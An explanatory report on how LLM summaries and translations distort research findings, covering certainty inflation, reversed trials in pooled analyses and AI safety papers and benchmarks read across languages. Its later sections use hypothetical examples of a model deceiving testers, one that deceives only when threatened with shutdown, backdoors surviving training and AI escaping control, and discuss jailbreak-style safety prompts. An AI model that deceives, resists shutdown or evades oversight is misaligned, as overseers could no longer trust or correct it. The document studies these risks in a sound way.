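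These results exaggerate the risk for ordinary research reading, because the models were small even by 2025 standards and a literature tool is more likely to use two or three steps than 50. Mohamed and colleagues also reduced the damage by giving stricter instructions and lowering the temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then stayed almost level. But a stable text can still be wrong, because a model that makes the same choices each time will also preserve an error from the first round.

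Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models, including small versions of Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.4, paraphrase 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model then judged whether the original or the paraphrase expressed more certainty.

Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases changed the level of certainty. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. When Belem and colleagues asked for a newspaper-style version of the scientific findings, the highest rate of change for any model rose to 75%. In one radiology example, the model's version gave a lung disease as the explanation, though the report had listed it as a possible one.

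In scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase, but in the radiology sentences, the share in which Claude had raised certainty grew from 20% after one pass to 40% after five. If each pass had independently affected 20% of the sentences, and no later pass had undone the change, the total after five would have been 67%. The slower growth suggests that some sentences are much more prone to this change than others, which is another reason to distrust the independence assumption.

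Belem and colleagues found that making models always pick the most probable next word worsened the problem, mainly by making claims more certain. Mohamed and colleagues found that nearly the same setting helped preserve the facts. Both results can hold because "the drug reduces mortality" names the same drug and outcome as "the drug may reduce mortality" but may be a more probable sentence. Developers therefore can't assume that a setting that preserves the facts will also preserve the source's caution.

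Changes in certainty are distortions, and they are hard to judge. The study's human annotators agreed only weakly with one another (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model's judgments, however, matched the average human judgment better than a typical annotator's did.

Research papers themselves may be becoming less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in abstracts on machine learning and language processing. Their frequency fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after LLMs became widely available. Authors using LLMs to edit their abstracts could explain the drop, but so could a change in writing fashion. If LLM editing is the cause, even faithful summaries will pass on the extra certainty.

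### What readers remember and trust

One might expect a researcher who has read a paper to notice when a summary contradicts it. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested a similar kind of memory in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. Participants watched a short animation in which a red car approaches a junction, marked with either a stop sign or a yield sign, and hits a pedestrian.

Between 24 and 48 hours later, the participants read a summary of the video and answered 12 questions, each with two options. Some of the summaries named the wrong sign. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), which describes an analysis of 328 people, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants still remembered other details well, and 96.6% knew whether the scene took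 place by day or at night.

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes a study in which researchers told some participants that an AI system had written the summary and others that a person had. It reports that this made no difference, and neither did participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it. A label such as "AI-generated summary" may therefore give readers little protection against a reversed finding.

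The size of the effect can't be applied directly to research. The experiment concerned a traffic accident, and viewers have little reason to memorize a road sign. Someone who has read a trial closely would probably remember better whether the drug worked. The comparison also combines the damage a misleading summary does to memory with the help an accurate one can give. The researchers edited AI-written summaries to insert the wrong sign, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would make that mistake. The models' unedited summaries had a different fault, as 19 of the 20 collected didn't mention the collision.

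In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, each participant read an article about drug development, Thai elections or shoplifting. Some then read a summary by GPT-4o or discussed the article with it, and in half of these groups the model mixed in false information. The misleading conversations increased false memories. But only 12 people in each group read the drug article, so the experiment can't show whether scientific content is more or less vulnerable to this effect than other content.

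Most readers of a summary have never read the paper. The summary can't distort their memory of it, and they must judge the summary by how it reads. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers can tell when an LLM has edited or written an abstract. They recruited 69 people with training in machine learning and chose 150 papers from before ChatGPT's release. Each paper had three abstracts: the original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the full paper.

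About half of the readers had to guess which kind of abstract they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. They mistook 20 of the 33 fully LLM-written abstracts for human work and recognized only three.

The other readers knew who had written each abstract. On a scale from −2 to +2, their average trust was 0.83 for the edited abstracts, 0.78 for the human ones and 0.54 for those written entirely by the model. When they saw all three versions of an abstract together, they strongly preferred the edited one.

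Akpinar and colleagues asked readers about qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness but didn't ask them to check the abstracts against the papers, so the study can't show whether readers would catch a reversed finding. It does show that readers can't rely on spotting LLM writing to decide which abstracts to check, even in their own field and with a small model. Readers also preferred the edited abstracts, which matters because many authors use LLMs to improve their English. If the editing reverses a finding, readers will see a polished abstract under the authors' names and have little reason to doubt it.

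### One reversed trial in a pooled result

When a systematic review pools several trials, an error in one can change the review's conclusion. Suppose five trials of equal size compare deaths with and without a drug. Each trial reports an odds ratio, the odds of death with the drug divided by the odds without it. Reviewers average the logarithms of these ratios because equally strong benefits and harms then differ only in sign.

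Suppose all five trials find a log odds ratio of −0.30, with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.25. The pooled estimate is

average = −0.30

standard error = 0.25 / √5 = 0.112

95% confidence interval = −0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.112 = −0.52 to −0.08

The odds ratio, converted back from logarithms, is 0.74, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.92. The interval excludes 1, so the review would conclude that the drug reduces deaths.

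If the reviewers enter one trial with the wrong sign, the average becomes (4 × −0.30 + 0.30) / 5, or −0.18. The odds ratio is now 0.84, and the interval runs from 0.67 to 1.04. Because the interval includes 1, the reviewers would call the evidence inconclusive.

A translation that swaps the column headings "treatment" and "control" would exactly reverse the sign of a trial's effect, as would one that labels the number of deaths as the number of survivors. An LLM that fills in a data table from the text could make either mistake without any translation. A missing "not" wouldn't usually reverse the sign, because it leaves the trial's numbers unchanged.

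| Trials in the analysis | Pooled odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five correct | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.92 |
| Four correct, one reversed | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.04 |
| Four correct, with the reversed trial left out | 0.74 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| Six correct, one reversed | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| Four correct, one reversed with half the standard error | 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.19 |

Leaving out the reversed trial restores the original conclusion with slightly less precision. Balk and colleagues advise repeating an analysis without the machine-translated trials, which would reveal the problem if the reversed trial was the only translated one.

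Reviewers also test whether trials disagree by more than chance would explain. With five equal trials, one of them reversed, this test gives a p-value of 0.33, so reviewers would see no sign of a problem. Each trial is too imprecise for one result in the opposite direction to seem unusual.

Reversing the result of a large trial does more damage. In the last row of the table, the reversed trial has half the standard error of the others, which requires roughly four times as many patients. It has as much weight as the other four trials together, so it cancels them. The review would then report an odds ratio of exactly 1 with a fairly narrow interval, which many readers would take as good evidence that the drug has no effect. However, the test for disagreement now gives a p-value of 0.02, which should prompt the reviewers to recheck the papers.

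Misreading null results can distort a review even when every number is correct. Each of the five original trials has an interval from 0.45 to 1.21, so none is statistically significant by itself. An LLM that summarizes them individually might describe each as showing "no effect". A reviewer counting these summaries would find five trials against the drug and none for it, but pooling the trials shows 26% lower odds of death. This pattern also occurs in real research, as in Altman and Bland's example of the clot-dissolving drugs.

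### A meaningless term that entered the literature

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a well-documented case of a garbled phrase spreading through papers. No such technique exists. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique that produces an image by moving a beam of electrons across a surface.

In November 2022, a Russian chemist used PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers, to point out the phrase in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, then searched for the phrase and found it in several other papers, most of them with authors from Iran.

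Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" was in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them. Commenters on Retraction Watch's article passed on another explanation. The Persian words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by one dot, so a typing mistake or a misreading could have led to the wrong English word.

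*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase both to an error in scanning two papers from the 1950s and to a separate translation error in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The Persian explanation fits the Iranian papers better because it accounts for the authors' nationality and for why the wrong word appears exactly where "scanning" should be. One journal corrected its paper by changing the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy". The scanning error may have put the phrase into digital text earlier, but there is no direct evidence that the Iranian authors took it from there.

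LLMs then learned the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues gave models snippets from the original papers to complete. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced the error. The models most likely learned it from CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training.

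By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. It's unclear how many got it from an LLM. Retraction Watch links some of the papers to paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, so copying between fraudulent papers may explain some of these cases. The count is therefore poor evidence of how fast an honest mistake would spread.

Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper, citing several other problems as well. Elsevier first defended the phrase in one of its papers, saying the editor had accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction, according to Snoswell and colleagues. A meaningless term had passed reviewers, editors and at least one publisher's investigation.

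A reversed claim would be much harder to trace than a nonsense phrase. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles a week, can search for "vegetative electron microscopy" because the phrase is always wrong. "The drug reduced mortality" is correct in many papers, so searching for it can't identify the papers where it is false.

### Research agents that rely on their own notes

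An AI research agent is an LLM that plans and carries out long, multi-step tasks, such as reading papers, running analyses and writing a report. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it typically writes notes to use later. Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem rewrite conversations into stored "facts" that the agent treats as true in later steps, according to a paper summary on the site OpenTrain. If a stored fact reverses a paper's finding, the error will carry into every later step that uses it.

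The notes themselves can deteriorate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each model made a change that could be undone, such as splitting a ledger into several files, and then had to undo it in a separate session. A perfect model would return the original document. After ten round trips, the documents' similarity scores against the originals were 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 72% for GPT-5.4.

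The decline came mostly from occasional severe errors. This is worrying for research notes because one important entry can be wrong while most of the file is correct. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading, writing and running code lowered their scores by another 6 points on average. Newer models may do better. The scores also don't measure how often edits reversed a statement's meaning.

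Most of the models kept Python code intact but did more damage to ordinary prose. Agents might therefore preserve findings better if they stored the outcome, direction and confidence interval in fixed fields instead of sentences. Nobody has tested this on reversed claims. Agents can also reduce the risk by adding new notes without rewriting old ones.

Reversed claims cause a further problem when an agent searches many papers for surprising results. Suppose it reads 10,000 papers on well-established findings, and 100 of them actually disagree with the accepted view. If the agent reverses 1% of claims at random, 99 of the other 9,900 papers will appear to disagree, as will 99 of the 100 real exceptions. Half of the apparent exceptions would then be reading errors, even though the agent read 99% of the papers correctly. If it chose its next experiments from this list, it would waste half of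 them.

Agreement between agents can be misleading. If 50 agents use the same notes, one reversed entry can lead all of them to the same wrong conclusion. A person who sees 50 matching reports may take them for 50 independent readings when there was only one.

### What can correct the error

Replication, which means repeating a study to see whether its result holds, produces new data that don't depend on anyone's reading of the old paper. But new trials only reduce the effect of a reversed trial that remains in the analysis. In the pooled example, it would take two more correct trials to move the whole interval below 1 again, and the odds ratio would then be 0.81, still weaker than the true 0.74.

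Replication is more likely to correct some errors than others. If a summary wrongly reports that a drug saves lives, other researchers have a reason to test the drug again, but if it wrongly reports no effect, they may lose interest, and the trial that would expose the mistake may never happen. Reversals that turn a benefit into a null or negative result could therefore last longer than those that create a false benefit, even if they occur less often.

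Going back to the original paper is much faster, if the reader can obtain it and someone can read its language. Rereading one passage takes agents very little effort. An agent could store the location of each source passage with its notes and check the passage again before basing an experiment on it. Correcting a note doesn't change the summaries and plans the agent has already written from it, but the stored locations would let the agent find everything that relied on the faulty passage and redo it.

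## AI safety research read across languages

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. Many of their most important results are negative or conditional. Testers report that they did not find a dangerous ability, or that a model behaved well under certain conditions. Companies and governments rely on these reports to decide whether to release or regulate a model. Someone who reads them in translation may miss the negation or the conditions.

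### What appears in which language

Much AI safety research is published in English. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* surveys Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. It cites several English papers on safety testing from the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab and describes a Chinese AI Safety Network whose website exists only in English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is also in English, although more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, nominated its advisory panel. Errors in translating these works mostly affect people who read them in other languages.

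Chinese standards and think-tank reports often appear only in Chinese at first. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University publishes English translations of many of them. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) lists five such documents, which took between five weeks and 19 months to translate. China's main safety standard for generative AI took effect in November 2025. A machine translation of the final text would have taken minutes, but CSET's translation is dated May 2026.

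Translation also brings findings to readers who would never have searched for them. For example, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* draws on a Chinese report by CAICT, a government think tank. According to the report, one Chinese model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers used prompts designed to provoke it. An imperfect translation of this result is more useful to an English-speaking safety researcher than none, provided it includes how the model was prompted.

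### One negative finding, translated and summarized

Suppose a Chinese paper reports, "We found no evidence of deception under these test conditions." In formal Chinese, the sentence might begin *wèi fāxiàn*, "did not find", and the denial would depend on the single character *wèi*. A translation or summary could lose several parts of the sentence:

| Output | What is missing | Effect on the claim |
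|---|---|---|
| We found evidence of deception under these test conditions. | The negation | Inverted |
| We found no evidence of deception. | The conditions | Broader |
| The model did not deceive anyone under these test conditions. | The reference to evidence | Stronger |
| The model does not deceive people. | The evidence, the conditions and the past tense | Broader and stronger |
| The tests rule out deception. | The limits of the tests | Inverted if the paper says that they can't rule it out |

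Translation is unlikely to cause the first error, since even small models seldom lose a Chinese negation in a short, simple sentence. The other errors are typical of summaries.

The difference between "no evidence" and "no deception" can be large. Suppose the testers held 300 conversations with the model and saw no deception. If the model deceives people in a share p of conversations, the chance of this result is

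(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is still about 5% when p is 1%. A model that deceives people in 1% of conversations could therefore pass the test. With a million conversations a day, it would do so 10,000 times.

In this example, the inverted claim may do less damage than the broader one. A false report of deception would alarm people, and someone would probably check the original paper. Readers have less reason to check the broader claim, "The model does not deceive people", because it is reassuring. When a paper reports that a safety measure failed, however, the inverted claim is the reassuring one. For example, dropping the "not" from "the training did not remove the hidden behaviour" makes it appear that the training worked.

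A translation or summary can reverse a conditional finding without dropping a negation. Suppose a paper says, "The model did not deceive its testers unless they threatened to shut it down." A summary that stops at "testers" reverses the finding for the cases with a threat, which matter most. Mistranslating "unless" as "if" would reverse it both with and without a threat.

A summary can mislead by keeping only half of a finding. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, describes a report by a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank. The think tank acknowledges that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, could escape human control. But it gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it considers loss of control unlikely in the near term. A summary could accurately report either the acknowledgment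 or the priority, and the two versions would suggest opposite policies. Leaving out "in the near term" would turn the second version into a general dismissal of the risk.

### Safety or security?

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so a translator into English often has to decide which is meant. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the translation of the generative AI standard, explains its choice in a note. The standard's own English title uses "Basic security requirements", but CSET usually chose "safety" because the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, while "security" would suggest protection against deliberate abuse or sabotage.

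In 2024, TC260, the Chinese committee responsible for cybersecurity standards, issued the technical document on which it later based the standard. Two published English versions translate the document's scope differently. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* has "corpus safety, model safety, and safety measures", while *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, has "training data security, model security, and security measures".

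Suppose a company announces that its model meets the standard's requirements for model *anquan*. If the translator writes "model security", English readers may think the company has protected the model against hackers. If the translator writes "model safety", AI safety researchers may think someone tested whether the model could escape human control.

The standard's main test, which neither reading describes, requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. According to CSET, an earlier draft was mostly about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The 2024 document encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that it set no specific tests for them and that a later draft of the national standard left those risks out.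 ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* adds the word "content", which gives English readers a better idea of the subject than "safety" or "security" alone.

The standard also contains clauses that are clearly about security. Companies must audit their software for vulnerabilities and check their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. CSET uses "security" for the audits. A translation tool that always translates *anquan* as the same English word would therefore get some clauses wrong, whichever word it used.

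The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Choosing the wrong one usually changes the subject of a claim without reversing it, but it can make a true denial false. For example, a laboratory might report that it had no *anquan* incidents, meaning that nobody broke into its systems. Translating this as "no safety incidents" instead of "no security incidents" would make it false if one of the laboratory's models had given a user dangerous medical advice.

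Sometimes only the surrounding text shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leaders published a major policy decision from a meeting known as the Third Plenum. Its official English version includes a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates this more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The second version makes it clearer that the Party may intend to regulate AI companies.

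Sheehan inferred the meaning of "safety" here from the clause's position. The clause comes after food safety, drug safety and biosafety in a passage on threats to the public, and a separate section deals with AI-generated content. Sheehan concludes that the clause refers to large-scale dangers and not to censorship, but can't tell which dangers the Party had in mind. Older Party statements that AI should be *anquan*, reliable and controllable were more about national security and control over the technology. A translation program that receives only the clause can't use this evidence.

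Some translators keep both meanings by writing "safety/security". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes an article added to China's Cybersecurity Law as calling for better "safety/security oversight". Ding uses the same form in the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. This works well for readers who know why the slash is there, but an LLM that shortens the text may keep only one of the two words.

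Translators' notes can also disappear. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, hosts a plain-text copy of CSET's 2024 translation. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* warns that the copy may omit footnotes and translators' notes. A literature tool that reads such a copy may find "safety" throughout, but no note that the Chinese authors chose "security" for their title.

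Inconsistent names also make documents harder to find. TC260 published the second version of another document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, in Chinese and English, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Yet CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, a news item from a digital policy project, calls it the "AI Security Governance Framework". The item still contains the words "ChatGPT said:", so an LLM probably wrote at least part of it. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) also uses "security" in a passage that mentions Asimov's laws of robotics, which most people writing in English would call a safety topic. Anyone looking for Chinese views on AI safety should search for both "safety" and "security".

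Another ambiguous term is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* explains that it literally means "general-purpose AI" but can also mean AGI, which usually implies a much more advanced system. If a company says it isn't developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the translation "general-purpose AI" suggests that it doesn't build chatbots like ChatGPT, while "AGI" suggests only that it isn't trying to match human abilities in general.

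### Measuring errors in translated benchmarks

Safety researchers also use translation to test models in many languages. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are first written in English. Thellmann and colleagues, whose Danish example about stopping distances appeared earlier, studied five general benchmarks that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. They measured how well software finds translation errors and how much those errors affect scores. Both matter for safety tests, although the study didn't include any.

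Professional linguists marked the errors in 225 translated items, 25 in each of nine languages. Four LLMs and the quality metric xCOMET-XXL then marked errors in the same items. Two marked passages counted as a match if their overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one. As in the earlier tests, the F1 score also accounts for false alarms.

| Software | Share of the experts' errors found | F1 |
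|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 32% | 0.28 |
| Mistral-Large | 17% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-4 | 8% | 0.13 |

GPT-5.2 agreed best with the linguists but still found fewer than half of the errors they marked. The xCOMET figures imply that only about a quarter of its marks matched an expert's. Some disagreements are about where an error begins and ends, and others are about whether the wording is wrong at all. Each language had only one linguist, so we can't tell how well two experts would have agreed.

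Thellmann and colleagues then examined how eight models answered 651 translated items from three of the benchmarks. Their statistical analysis allowed for whether a model could answer the English original and for faults that were already in the English text. When GPT-5.2 did the marking, an item with a translation error had a 6.8-point lower chance of a correct answer, and 63% of the translated answers involved such an item. The approximate overall loss is

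0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 percentage points

This association doesn't prove that the errors caused the whole loss. When the researchers estimated what the models would have scored without translation errors, the ranking barely changed. A leaderboard can therefore be useful even if every score on it is too low, but pass-or-fail results are more sensitive to low scores. If a safety test had a 90% pass mark and a similar loss, a model that deserved 92% would fail.

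None of the paper's examples reverses a claim, although several change the question completely. In an ethics question, the answer "Wrong" became *Faux* in French, which means that a statement is false, not that an action is immoral. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026), which used LLMs to examine the same collection, found that most errors concerned accuracy rather than style, and that many were serious.

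### When translation changes the right answer to a safety test

A typical safety test contains harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. A lost negation can move a request from one group to the other while its label stays the same. "Which cleaning products should I not mix?" is a sensible question. Without "not", it sounds like a request for a toxic gas recipe, and a model that refuses it will wrongly be marked as overcautious. In the other direction, "Persuade my friend not to take her heart medicine" becomes harmless without "not", and a model that helps will wrongly fail.

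Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) come closest to measuring this problem, in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*. They used LLMs, mainly GPT-5-mini, to translate English tests into 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Turkish. Another model, Gemma 3-12B, then classified 1,213 safety prompts as harmful or harmless, judging the English version and each translation separately.

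Gemma gave the translation the same label as the English prompt in 92.6% of cases. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% harmless in translation. But many of these changes may be Gemma's own mistakes, because it agreed with the tests' official labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. On the translations, it agreed with them on 85.2% to 88.4%, depending on the language. Al Sahili and colleagues treat this drop of up to 3.5 percentage points as a rough indication of how much translation changes the labels.

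The results were much more favourable when the same model saw each translation next to the original. It judged that 99.6% of the translations had kept the intent or the mathematical content. This test also included conversations and mathematics problems. The first method probably exaggerates the problem, since Gemma's judgement of a borderline prompt could change even if the translation was perfect. The second probably understates it, since LLM judges tend to be lenient. The categories in the second test were "preserved", "softened", "intensified" and "changed", so a reversed request had no category of its own.

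Other projects have had people check the translations. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used Google Translate to translate its prompts. Human reviewers read 100 randomly chosen prompts in each language and agreed with about 97% of the translations on average. XSafety, a test with 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, went through machine translation and then two rounds of professional proofreading. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that more than 99% of a 10% sample then passed inspection. Professional proofreading seems worth the cost, though the 97% and 99% figures may reflect different standards.

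An LLM may also refuse to translate a harmful prompt in a safety test, a problem that most research papers don't have. In a trial by Al Sahili and colleagues, some of GPT-4o's failed Thai translations looked like refusals. If researchers drop these prompts, the translated test may lose its most dangerous requests and become easier to pass. Some prompts also stay in English by mistake. This happened to 1.2% of the prompts and questions in the finished collection, even though they had passed the automatic format checks.

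Translation errors don't explain all the differences in safety between languages. In one test, Al Sahili and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on the same prompts was only about six percentage points lower in Turkish. If bad translations had made the Turkish prompts harmless, Qwen should have answered many more of them too. Most of Llama's drop therefore probably comes from the model itself.

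*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) likewise found that translation quality explained little of the overall variation in safety but mattered much more for individual prompts. On the paper's scale, the average safety gap between languages was 0.58 for badly translated prompts and 0.13 for well translated ones. A few bad translations can therefore produce the most striking examples of unsafe behaviour, so researchers should check the translation before publishing an example.

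In the same study, native speakers found some translated prompts less threatening or less specific than the originals, even though the translations were accurate. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, after government institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages. They recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

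The models' answers can be misread too. Vij and colleagues report that refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi avoided saying "no" directly, which would be impolite. An LLM judge could mistake these refusals for agreement. In Malay and Kiswahili, among other languages, some answers opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. A judge could mistake these answers for refusals. The institutes found that people still needed to check the judge's decisions.

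No published study seems to have counted reversed claims in translated AI safety papers, standards or tests. The figures above can't be used to calculate a rate, because they combine reversals with other translation errors or with the judge's mistakes. Bilingual readers could start a count with the prompts whose labels changed, which Al Sahili and colleagues are releasing. They would also need to read a random sample of the remaining prompts, since Gemma may have missed some reversals.
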